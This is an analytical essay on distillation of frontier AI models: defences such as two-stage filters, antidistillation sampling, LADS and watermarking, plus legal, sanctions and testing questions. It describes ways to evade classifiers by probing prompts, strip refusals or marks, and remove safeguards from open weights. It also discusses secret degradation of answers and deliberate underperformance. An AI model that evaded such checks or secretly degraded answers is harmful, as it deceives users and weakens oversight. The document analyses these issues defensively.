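Anthropic's October post reports "early evidence" that its newer defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, explains that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

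Anthropic credits three measures. It restricts the reuse of encrypted reasoning, as described above. It uses a two-stage filter to block requests that try to extract the reasoning. At the time of the post, the filter covered Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Finally, Anthropic bans accounts faster, caps usage and charges for some blocked requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. For comparison, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

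Anthropic made the measurement on its own platform, and KultureGeek points out that nobody has audited it independently. The figure covers reasoning tokens, so a rival that collects millions of final answers doesn't affect it. It also excludes what rivals take from other providers and any transcripts they buy. Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts. A company can count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers have moved to another provider, Anthropic's figure improves even though the total amount of copying may not have fallen.

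The number of reasoning traces copiers still get matters more than the percentage blocked. If they would otherwise have extracted ten million traces, a cut of 90 to 99% leaves 100,000 to a million. The student model s1 learned from 1,000 traces, and DeepSeek trained R1's student models on about 800,000 samples. So the remaining traces could still be enough to teach a useful skill, depending on their quality and on how many companies share them.

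Anthropic concedes that it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt against its new defences, according to KultureGeek. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold up against new techniques, and accepts that they can block legitimate requests. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Its help page says only that the checks on reasoning make campaigns "more difficult to execute".

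The Straits Times also quotes the company's description of its filter as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". If that is accurate, the filter should be more useful against copying than against weapons work, because one dangerous reply can do harm but a copier needs a great many replies.

### How many honest requests a filter blocks

Anthropic puts the filter's false-positive rate below 0.1%. A false-positive rate normally means the share of honest cases that a filter wrongly flags. News reports don't say whether the cases here are requests, conversations or accounts. If they are requests, Anthropic's figure means that the filter would wrongly block fewer than 1,000 of every million honest requests.

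Whether 1,000 is a lot depends on how many harvesting requests the filter blocks at the same time. Suppose it catches 95% of them, which is an assumption and not a published figure:

| Harvesting requests per million honest ones | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
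| 10 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The filter has the same error rates in every row. When harvesting is rare, most of the people it blocks are innocent because innocent users far outnumber harvesters. In the third row, only 9% of blocks would be correct even if the filter caught every harvesting request. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, making 49% of the blocks in that row correct.

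A two-stage filter can reduce the share of honest requests wrongly blocked while using little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a filter for harmful content, in which a fast classifier checks everything and a slower, more accurate one checks only what the first flags. If the fast classifier flags 5% of honest requests and the slow one wrongly blocks 2% of those, the filter blocks 0.1% of honest requests, or 1,000 in a million. The fast classifier alone would block 50,000.

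Judging accounts by many requests helps even more, if the mistakes are independent. An honest account that sends 1,000 requests would then have one wrongly blocked on average, and only about one such account in 270 would have five or more. An account that sends 1,000 harvesting requests would have about 950 blocked, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But real mistakes tend to cluster, because a developer whose program adds the same unusual instruction to every request may set off the filter every time and look like a copier. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, so an honest customer may have to pay for a request that was wrongly blocked.

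### Changing answers so that they teach less

Detection requires the provider to decide which users are honest. Another approach is to give every user answers that a student model learns less from. In 2025 Savani and colleagues proposed doing this with antidistillation sampling, which changes how the model picks each token.

The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It also needs a set of test problems, on which it can measure the stand-in's loss L. Before the teacher writes each token, the method works as follows:

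1. The teacher computes its usual probability p(v) for each possible token v.
2. The provider estimates how much training on v would harm the stand-in. Training on v moves the stand-in's weights in the direction that makes v more likely, so the harm is h(v) = ∇L · ∇log q(v), where q(v) is the stand-in's own probability for v, and ∇ gives the change in a quantity for a small change in each weight. A positive h(v) means that learning v would increase the loss.
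3. The provider multiplies p(v) by e^(λh(v)), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and samples the token from them.

The number λ sets how strongly the method favours harmful tokens. When the tokens with positive harm scores only change the wording, the customer loses little. But suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 99% and a wrong digit 1%, and their harm scores are 0 and 2. The chance of the wrong digit then rises to 2.7% with λ at 0.5, and to 36% with λ at 2. The provider therefore has to choose between a stronger defence and a more reliable product.

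Savani and colleagues designed the method for reasoning traces, where odd wording hardly matters to a customer who only wants the final answer. They reported that the altered traces were much less useful for training, but the teacher remained useful in practice. A provider that already hides the traces, however, can alter only the text the customer reads. Diao and colleagues object that such methods bias the answers and can make them worse for honest users. The defence also depends on the real student reacting to the altered text as the stand-in student does.

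Customers may also object in principle to a provider changing replies without telling them. Willison (2026) records that Anthropic withdrew a policy of silently changing some of Claude's replies after researchers protested.

### Giving each customer normal answers and the copier repeated ones

Diao and colleagues' own method, Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling or LADS, doesn't change the probabilities. It changes where the random numbers come from:

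1. The provider's software assigns each question to a group of questions with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many times the same account has asked a question in that group.
3. It combines the group and the count with a secret key to produce a seed, the starting value for a stream of random-looking numbers.
4. The model uses that stream for every random choice in its answer.

Suppose a model, when asked to suggest a drink, should say "tea" 60% of the time and "milk" 40%. Ordinary software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "tea" if the number is below 0.6. Under LADS, the number for every account's first question of this type might be 0.71, so they all get "milk", and the number for the second might be 0.22, so they all get "tea". A customer who asks a hundred times still gets "tea" about sixty times, in an unpredictable order. But a copier who asks once from each of fifty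 accounts gets "milk" fifty times and learns nothing about how often the model says "tea".

The mathematics is simplest for a model that generates text without being asked a question. If a copier collects T answers from each of K accounts, ordinary sampling gives K × T independent answers, while LADS gives every account the same T answers. The bound on the gap between a student's loss on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts and 200 answers from each, the copier pays for 10,000 answers but gets only 200 different ones, and the bound is about seven times as large as under ordinary sampling. For a model that answers questions, the increase also depends on how many different questions the task allows, so it is greatest for narrow tasks.

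Diao and colleagues tested LADS on mathematics and programming, with a large Qwen model as the teacher and three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Students trained on answers collected under LADS did substantially worse than those trained on ordinary answers. Experiments with image generators, in which the copier spread its requests over 50 accounts, gave a similar result.

An honest customer with one account loses nothing, as long as nobody without the key can tell the numbers from truly random ones. This same property makes pseudorandom functions impossible to learn. A company that uses several accounts for legitimate reasons might get less varied answers. The defence also has little effect when a model is almost certain of its answer, because independent answers would be nearly identical anyway.

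LADS is a counterexample to the strongest version of the opposing case, because it leaves each answer as useful to the customer as before but makes a collection of answers from many accounts less useful for training a student model.

### Marking answers to identify a student later

A provider can also put a hidden statistical mark in its answers and look for it in other models. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how often a text uses the favoured half.

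According to Diao and colleagues, Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that such marks are "radioactive". A student that trains on marked text picks up traces of the preference, and a test can detect these traces even when only a small part of the student's training data was marked. GINSEW instead adds a secret wave pattern to the sampling process, and Antidistillation Fingerprinting adds a penalty that leaves a fingerprint.

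The provider can test for copying with ordinary statistics. Suppose an unrelated model picks favoured tokens 50% of the time and a student of the marked teacher picks them 52% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, an unrelated model would reach 52% by chance about one time in ten, so that result would be weak evidence of copying. In 10,000 tokens, it would do so only about once in 30,000 tests. The provider can run this test on someone else's model using only its answers, and a few dozen long ones may be enough.

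A mark gives the provider evidence of copying but doesn't make the copied skill any worse. That evidence matters only if a court, a government or a customer will act on it. A positive test also doesn't prove that the accused company queried the provider, because the company may have trained on another model's text that already carried the mark.

### Ten defences against six ways of copying

Studies of defences usually differ in their models, budgets and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common test for six methods of copying and ten defences. Two of the researchers also developed one of the ten defences, the traffic detector.

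| Type of defence | Methods | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting collection | The traffic detector, PRADA, SEAT | Separating harvesting queries from ordinary ones |
| Making answers teach less | Antidistillation sampling, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | A worse student |
| Marking answers | Antidistillation Fingerprinting, GINSEW, Radioactivity | Finding the mark in the student |
| Comparing finished models | DuFFin | Telling students from unrelated models |

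DuFFin tests a suspected copy and unrelated models with the same set of diagnostic questions, and compares how often each one's answers agree with the original model's. Unlike a watermark, it does not change the original model's answers.

To test methods that alter a teacher model's answers so that a student model learns less from them, Liu and colleagues sent questions to a teacher and kept both the original and altered versions of its answers. They trained a new student on each version in the same way, so any difference between the students came from the alteration. The teacher in the defence experiments was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and the students began as a Qwen model with 7 billion. Most experiments used 1,000 queries, but a separate experiment on the effect of the number of queries used 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

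No copying method in the benchmark was best on every measure, so the ranking depends on what the copier wants. The defences also varied in how well they worked against different methods, so success against one is poor evidence of success against the others. The benchmark also includes copiers who try to remove the marks from the text before training. Weakening the marks could also make the student less capable and less faithful to the teacher.

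The experiments allowed at most 10,000 queries, less than a thousandth of the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. We can't tell from these experiments whether a defence that makes 1,000 answers much less useful would still matter to someone with millions.

### Less to learn or a higher price

Hiding the reasoning and antidistillation sampling both reduce what a student model can learn from each exchange, but they also make the service somewhat less useful to the customer. LADS reduces what the student can learn from a whole collection of exchanges. Detection, bans and charges mean the copier has to make more attempts to obtain an answer, but the student can learn just as much from each answer obtained. Marking the answers adds a risk that the copier will be caught.

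A higher price protects some abilities much better than others. Suppose defences raise the cost of a good reasoning trace to $10. A set of 1,000 traces, like s1's, would then cost $10,000, which any serious developer could afford. A set of 800,000, like the one used for R1's students, would cost $8 million. Raising the price therefore probably protects knowledge most, because knowledge takes far more examples to copy. To protect the teacher's way of working, a provider has to hide the reasoning itself, because even a few leaked traces may be enough to copy it.

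## What follows for the protection of frontier systems

Defences against copying cost money and make a service less useful, so a developer has to decide how much protection is worthwhile. Governments can also make copying more expensive, but some of the measures they favour would hinder the outside researchers who check what these models can do.

### Stolen weights and harvested answers

A rival can steal a model's weights or copy the model through its answers, and the two kinds of loss differ in most practical respects:

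| | Stolen weights | Harvested answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the copier gets | The model itself | Training data for another model |
| How close the result is | Identical | Approximate, and best on the tasks sampled |
| What else the copier needs | Computers to run the model | A strong base model, computers for training, and skilled staff |
| Main expense | One break-in or one corrupt insider | Fees, accounts and training, again for each new teacher |
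| Whether the provider can interrupt it | Not once the file has left | At any time during the collection |

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up about two terabytes, which can be transferred in under five hours at one gigabit per second. Someone who steals the weights gets abilities that no customer has seen, and can read the model's reasoning or retrain it to stop refusing requests. Much of this is lost when a thief instead trains a copy on the model's answers. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, the original model's weights retained suppressed knowledge of Korean, but little of it passed to the student model trained on its outputs.

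Harvesting a model's answers has advantages over stealing the model itself. A copier can move to each new model the day it goes on sale, while a stolen model becomes outdated. CNAS points out that harvesting also spares Chinese developers' limited supply of chips, because the provider's computers generate the answers.

Better security for the weights can't prevent rivals from measuring or copying a model's abilities through its answers, because customers have to receive those answers in a form they can read. Defences against harvesting answers would, in turn, do little to protect a company with poor security, since a rival who could steal the weights would not need to question the model.

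### A lead measured in months

Frontier developers spend billions of dollars on training and try to earn it back through subscriptions and API fees. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that this works only while rivals can't offer the same abilities.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and sells for 18 months. It earns $200 million a month above its running costs while no rival matches it, and $20 million a month afterwards. With a seven-month lead, it earns $1.62 billion, for a profit of $620 million. With a four-month lead, the profit falls to $80 million, and with three months the developer loses $100 million. Each extra month of lead is worth $180 million, so a defence that delays a rival by two months could be well worth it even though the rival still catches up.

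These numbers are invented, and they omit the effect on customers. When a rival arrives, customers save much of what the developer loses, through lower prices. But if developers expected very short leads, they would have less reason to pay for expensive training runs, and customers might wait longer for better models.

A defence against copying can extend the lead only by the time copying saves the rival. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that ending the copying would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards the work on swarms of cooperating agents at Moonshot as the company's own.

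The first reports of an actual delay came in November. Z.AI (Zhipu) missed its planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is thin evidence from a single source, and GLM-5.5 was a difficult project anyway, with roughly 3 trillion parameters compared with 750 billion for GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released that week.

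Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that measures against distillation should mostly affect post-training, and so the smaller releases between flagships. He expects limits on computing power to hurt the flagships, which need large pretraining runs. Z.AI released the smaller model but was late with the flagship, which is a little odd if the safeguards caused the delay. They may have slowed both models, but a shortage of computing power would explain the flagship's delay at least as well.

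Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. But a source quoted in cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück* said Moonshot now relies more on Google's and Meta's models for distillation because Claude and ChatGPT have become harder to access. If that is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences protected their newest abilities but left Moonshot with other good models to distil from.

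### Selling to fewer people

The most direct way to prevent harvesting is not to sell the answers. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos with about 40 organisations in the United States and Britain whose technology supports critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not sell a model of the same class to the public until June, when it released Claude Fable 5. OpenAI restricted the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported in September that only a small group of testers would get those capabilities in full.

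Both companies did this mainly because they feared that attackers would use the models, so any protection against copying was a side benefit, and it was incomplete. In April, while access to Mythos was still limited to those organisations, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access. About five months after Mythos Preview, Zhipu had an open-weight model with comparable skill at building cyber exploits, whether or not it gained that skill by copying.

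Restricting access to a model costs the developer sales. In the example above, holding the model back for two months would postpone $400 million of income, less whatever the chosen customers paid. The delay may not lengthen the developer's lead. Suppose a rival needs seven months of access to copy the model. The developer then has the market to itself for seven months, whether sales start in January or March. But if the rival would have reached the same level independently in September, waiting until March cuts the exclusive period to six months. Holding the model back is worthwhile only if the developer gains something in the meantime, for example by using the model in its own research.

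Restricting access also harms the public, because defenders need these abilities as much as attackers do. ASIS International quotes a *New York Times* report that many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies had no access to Mythos, although they run software in which it had found vulnerabilities. The organisations chosen for access could find and repair flaws in their own systems, while everyone else depended on others to share the repairs.

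Anthropic tried a compromise with Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Most customers can still buy the new model, but anyone trying to copy it has to get past the classifiers to get Fable 5's best answers in those areas.

### Whether copies lose their safeguards

Officials and developers often say that a copy is more dangerous than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". Just Security's article predicts that the copied abilities will reach Chinese military and intelligence systems without safety constraints. It mentions research suggesting that distillation can weaken safety training, but describes no test that isolates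 this effect in the accused companies' models.

A provider's filters run on its own servers, so they aren't copied when somebody trains a model on its answers. The original model's refusals can carry over, however. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's conversations learned to decline unpleasant requests. Refusals won't carry over if the copier collects only programming answers, which contain hardly any refusals, or deletes the refusals before training. The copy's behaviour then depends on whatever safety training its developer adds.

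Refusals also limit what a copier can take. If a teacher model won't explain how to make a nerve agent, a student model trained on its answers has to get that knowledge elsewhere. This protection is much weaker for skills with both good and bad uses. Someone who copies a model's ability to find mistakes in software has copied much of what an attacker needs, without asking any question that a filter would flag as harmful.

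The most concrete evidence of danger concerns open weights. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China write in a joint report that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about powerful models that anyone can download, whether or not their developers ever sent Claude a query.

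Researchers could separately test the claim that distillation causes the missing safeguards. They would train three versions of one base model, the first on a teacher model's answers with the refusals left in, the second on the same answers with the refusals removed, and the third on a similar amount of text from another source. They would then measure how often each version complies with harmful requests and how competently it carries them out. If the first version refused as often as the third, distillation itself wouldn't be the cause.

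### What the law covers

A provider's terms of service are its simplest legal protection. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers from using its services to develop competing products, including by training AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) calls this clause "absurdly broad" because it could cover almost any AI research. A contract is also hard to enforce against a company in another country that bought its access from a reseller under false names. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted at the time that Anthropic announced no lawsuits when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February.

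Copyright is poorly suited to preventing this kind of copying. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so text that a model wrote by itself may belong to nobody. Copyright also protects wording, but a copier wants the skill behind it, and a student model that has learned to solve equations need not repeat any of its teacher's sentences.

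Trade-secret law would clearly cover stolen weights, which are valuable because the developer keeps them secret. Just Security's article calls it a novel question whether harvested answers qualify. Answers are harder to treat as secret because the provider sells them to millions of people. Federal law also allows reverse engineering (working out how a product works by studying it), though a copier who lied to get access has a weaker claim to that exception. A hidden reasoning trace is probably easier to protect than an answer, because the provider has tried to keep it secret.

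Laws against fraud look more promising. Just Security's article suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, may apply more directly because the copiers used false credentials. CNAS adds wire fraud and, for people who sell the credentials, possibly money laundering. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, naming defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. A court can rule against defendants abroad, but collecting damages from them or arresting them is much harder.

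Fedasiuk wants the government to take the same approach and punish industrial-scale fraud, not distillation. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any legitimate customer can turn answers into training data. A ban would also mainly protect two or three large companies at the expense of other developers. But his rule wouldn't cover a rival that openly bought access under its own name and broke only the terms of service.

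The law can also make defence harder. Companies need to compare their records to find a copying campaign spread over several services, but CNAS reports that they hesitate because of competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers. Amazon also promises users of its cloud service that it won't share their inputs or the models' outputs with the models' developers, so Anthropic may be unable to detect someone copying Claude through Amazon.

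### Sanctions threatened and sanctions imposed

By December 2026, the American government had responded to distillation mostly with warnings, information sharing and proposals. In his memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop good practice with them. He also wrote that the administration would explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties.

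The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), sponsored by Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, would go further. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them. CNAS adds that the State Department would keep a public list of offenders. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but it was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

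A second, milder bill was introduced on 22 October and sent to a House committee. It would have the government's standards institute agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary advice on stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The administration could act without either bill through the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. He probably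 meant marks like those Sander and colleagues studied, but no one can judge the government's tests unless it publishes them. A day later, a senior White House official accused Moonshot by name (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

Several of the accused companies faced American restrictions of some kind, but no public report up to early December described a sanction imposed for distillation. The US government put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List on 23 November. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* quotes Alibaba's reply that the listing was "erroneous" because the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* also connects the listings to an investigation of chip shipments, and reports that they were the first additions since October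 2025.

Adding a company to the Entity List may not help much. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic still counted over 3.4 million exchanges between Zhipu and Claude in the summer of 2026. One reason, according to CNAS, is that the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing or answers sold through an API as controlled items, so a listing may not stop an American company from selling answers to a listed one. Congress could close that gap by passing another bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

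Just Security's article proposes three stages of escalation. The government would first list the companies, then declare an emergency that lets it bar American cloud firms from supplying them with computing power for training, and finally cut them off from the American financial system if they didn't stop. The article concedes that China could retaliate by withholding critical minerals. CNAS would begin the financial sanctions with the resellers that provide access. This order is sensible because losing their resellers would make collecting a model's answers more expensive for every copier at once. But some resellers already list banned accounts as an ordinary expense, and they can reopen under new names.

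The House committees' report of 20 November addresses the people who use copied models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and their removal from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Such bans would reduce copiers' potential income in America and some security risks, but they wouldn't make copying harder.

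The committees also want an American programme to build open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that it would include "lawful access" to frontier models for training, meaning that American developers would distil the leading models with permission. The committees evidently believe that a model's answers are valuable training data, and object to who takes them and how. The proposal would need the frontier developers' consent, or enough payment to offset the competition.

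### The developers' own use of other people's work

Many people find it hard to sympathise with companies that trained on text without asking permission. Anthropic settled with authors for about $3,000 a book, covering some 500,000 works, and has faced a separate case over material from Reddit. After the accusations in February, Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

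Just Security's article replies that the copiers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced abilities from a foreign military. The last point is a fair answer on national security, since that interest doesn't depend on whether Anthropic behaved well, but it does less for a developer that wants compensation. If a company may learn from a novelist's sentences without permission, it is hard to explain why a rival may not learn from the company's model, except by pointing to the contract or the false accounts. And the article acknowledges that American developers may themselves have broken the terms of some websites they copied.

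### Outside testers need the same access

An independent tester who wants to know a model's success rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, may need about 2,400 questions. These could look a lot like harvesting to a provider's detector, because a program would be sending thousands of similar, difficult questions from a new account. A tester investigating dangerous abilities will also ask about the subjects that filters block. A tester checking whether a model is deliberately underperforming would like to read its reasoning, which providers hide from everyone to keep it from copiers.

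Anthropic ran into a related problem when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. Besides the visible safeguards, it had added one for requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user, by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal computation as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. The announcement didn't mention this safeguard, but Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. The card estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

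With the measure, Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful models without adequate safeguards. It wasn't aimed at harvesting, which already triggered a visible switch to Opus 4.8. But like any secret change to a model's answers, the measure raised the question of whether users can trust what they get.

Researchers objected strongly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who hesitated to use the model because they couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the safeguard. Anthropic had used reports of mistaken refusals to make its filters more precise, but users can't report a silent safeguard's mistakes because they can't see them. The essay also warns that the company could quietly widen the safeguard's scope, and that withholding help with AI research would concentrate power in the few companies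 that already have the best models.

Secretly spoiling a model's answers distorts measurements of its abilities. Suppose a model can answer 80% of a set of questions about training methods, and the provider secretly spoils a quarter of its answers, making them all wrong. The tester records 60% and has no way of knowing that the figure is too low. If the provider marks those answers instead, the tester can set them aside, find a score of 80% on the rest, and report that a quarter of the test is missing. People who study how models are built are probably affected more often than the small share of total traffic suggests, because the affected requests were concentrated in a few organisations and these people are likely to work in one of them.

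A serious argument for secrecy was that it gives attackers much less guidance. When a system issues warnings, an attacker can try many versions of a prompt and keep the ones that don't trigger one. Britain's AI Security Institute had used this method against Anthropic's classifiers. Commenters on the essay disagreed about how well secrecy would work against a determined state or company. One thought experts would soon recognise the weakened answers, and another doubted that people who had never seen the model at full strength could do so.

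Anthropic backed down within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its admission that "we made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason. Anthropic explained that it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could target that kind more narrowly and release the model sooner, whereas a visible one has to withstand people who probe it. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. The visible version also seems to flag more harmless requests. One commenter was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published paper, but knew about the switch.

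### Advice to alter answers in secret

Three months later, in a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that developers "subtly alter responses" for suspected harvesters to make the answers less useful as training data. Anthropic had abandoned a similar approach.

Secrecy makes more sense against a copier, because if the provider announced which answers it had altered, the copier would simply delete them. But the agencies also report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A copier can, for example, run code and discard it if it fails. The alterations would therefore do the most harm where answers are hard to check, as in legal or medical advice, and honest users would also be least able to check those answers.

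If there were 1,000 harvesting requests for every million honest ones, and Anthropic's filter had the error rates assumed earlier, slightly more than half of the altered answers would go to honest users. A user whose request is blocked can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may act on it. Diao and colleagues' method of giving many accounts the same randomness is much safer for honest users because it doesn't make individual answers worse.

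Providers could reduce the conflict by registering independent testers and exempting them from these measures. They could also let the testers read hidden reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. That would help researchers whom the provider accepts, but the provider would have a say in who examines its products. The provider would also know which requests are tests, and could give the registered accounts a better version of the model than its customers get.

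A tester could check for this by sending some of the questions through an ordinary account. If the registered account scored 80% on 1,000 questions and the ordinary one 70%, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ordinary account might have scored lower because the provider had mistaken it for a copier and altered its answers. The tester couldn't tell which had happened unless the provider disclosed every alteration, and a provider that follows the agencies' advice has a reason not to disclose them.
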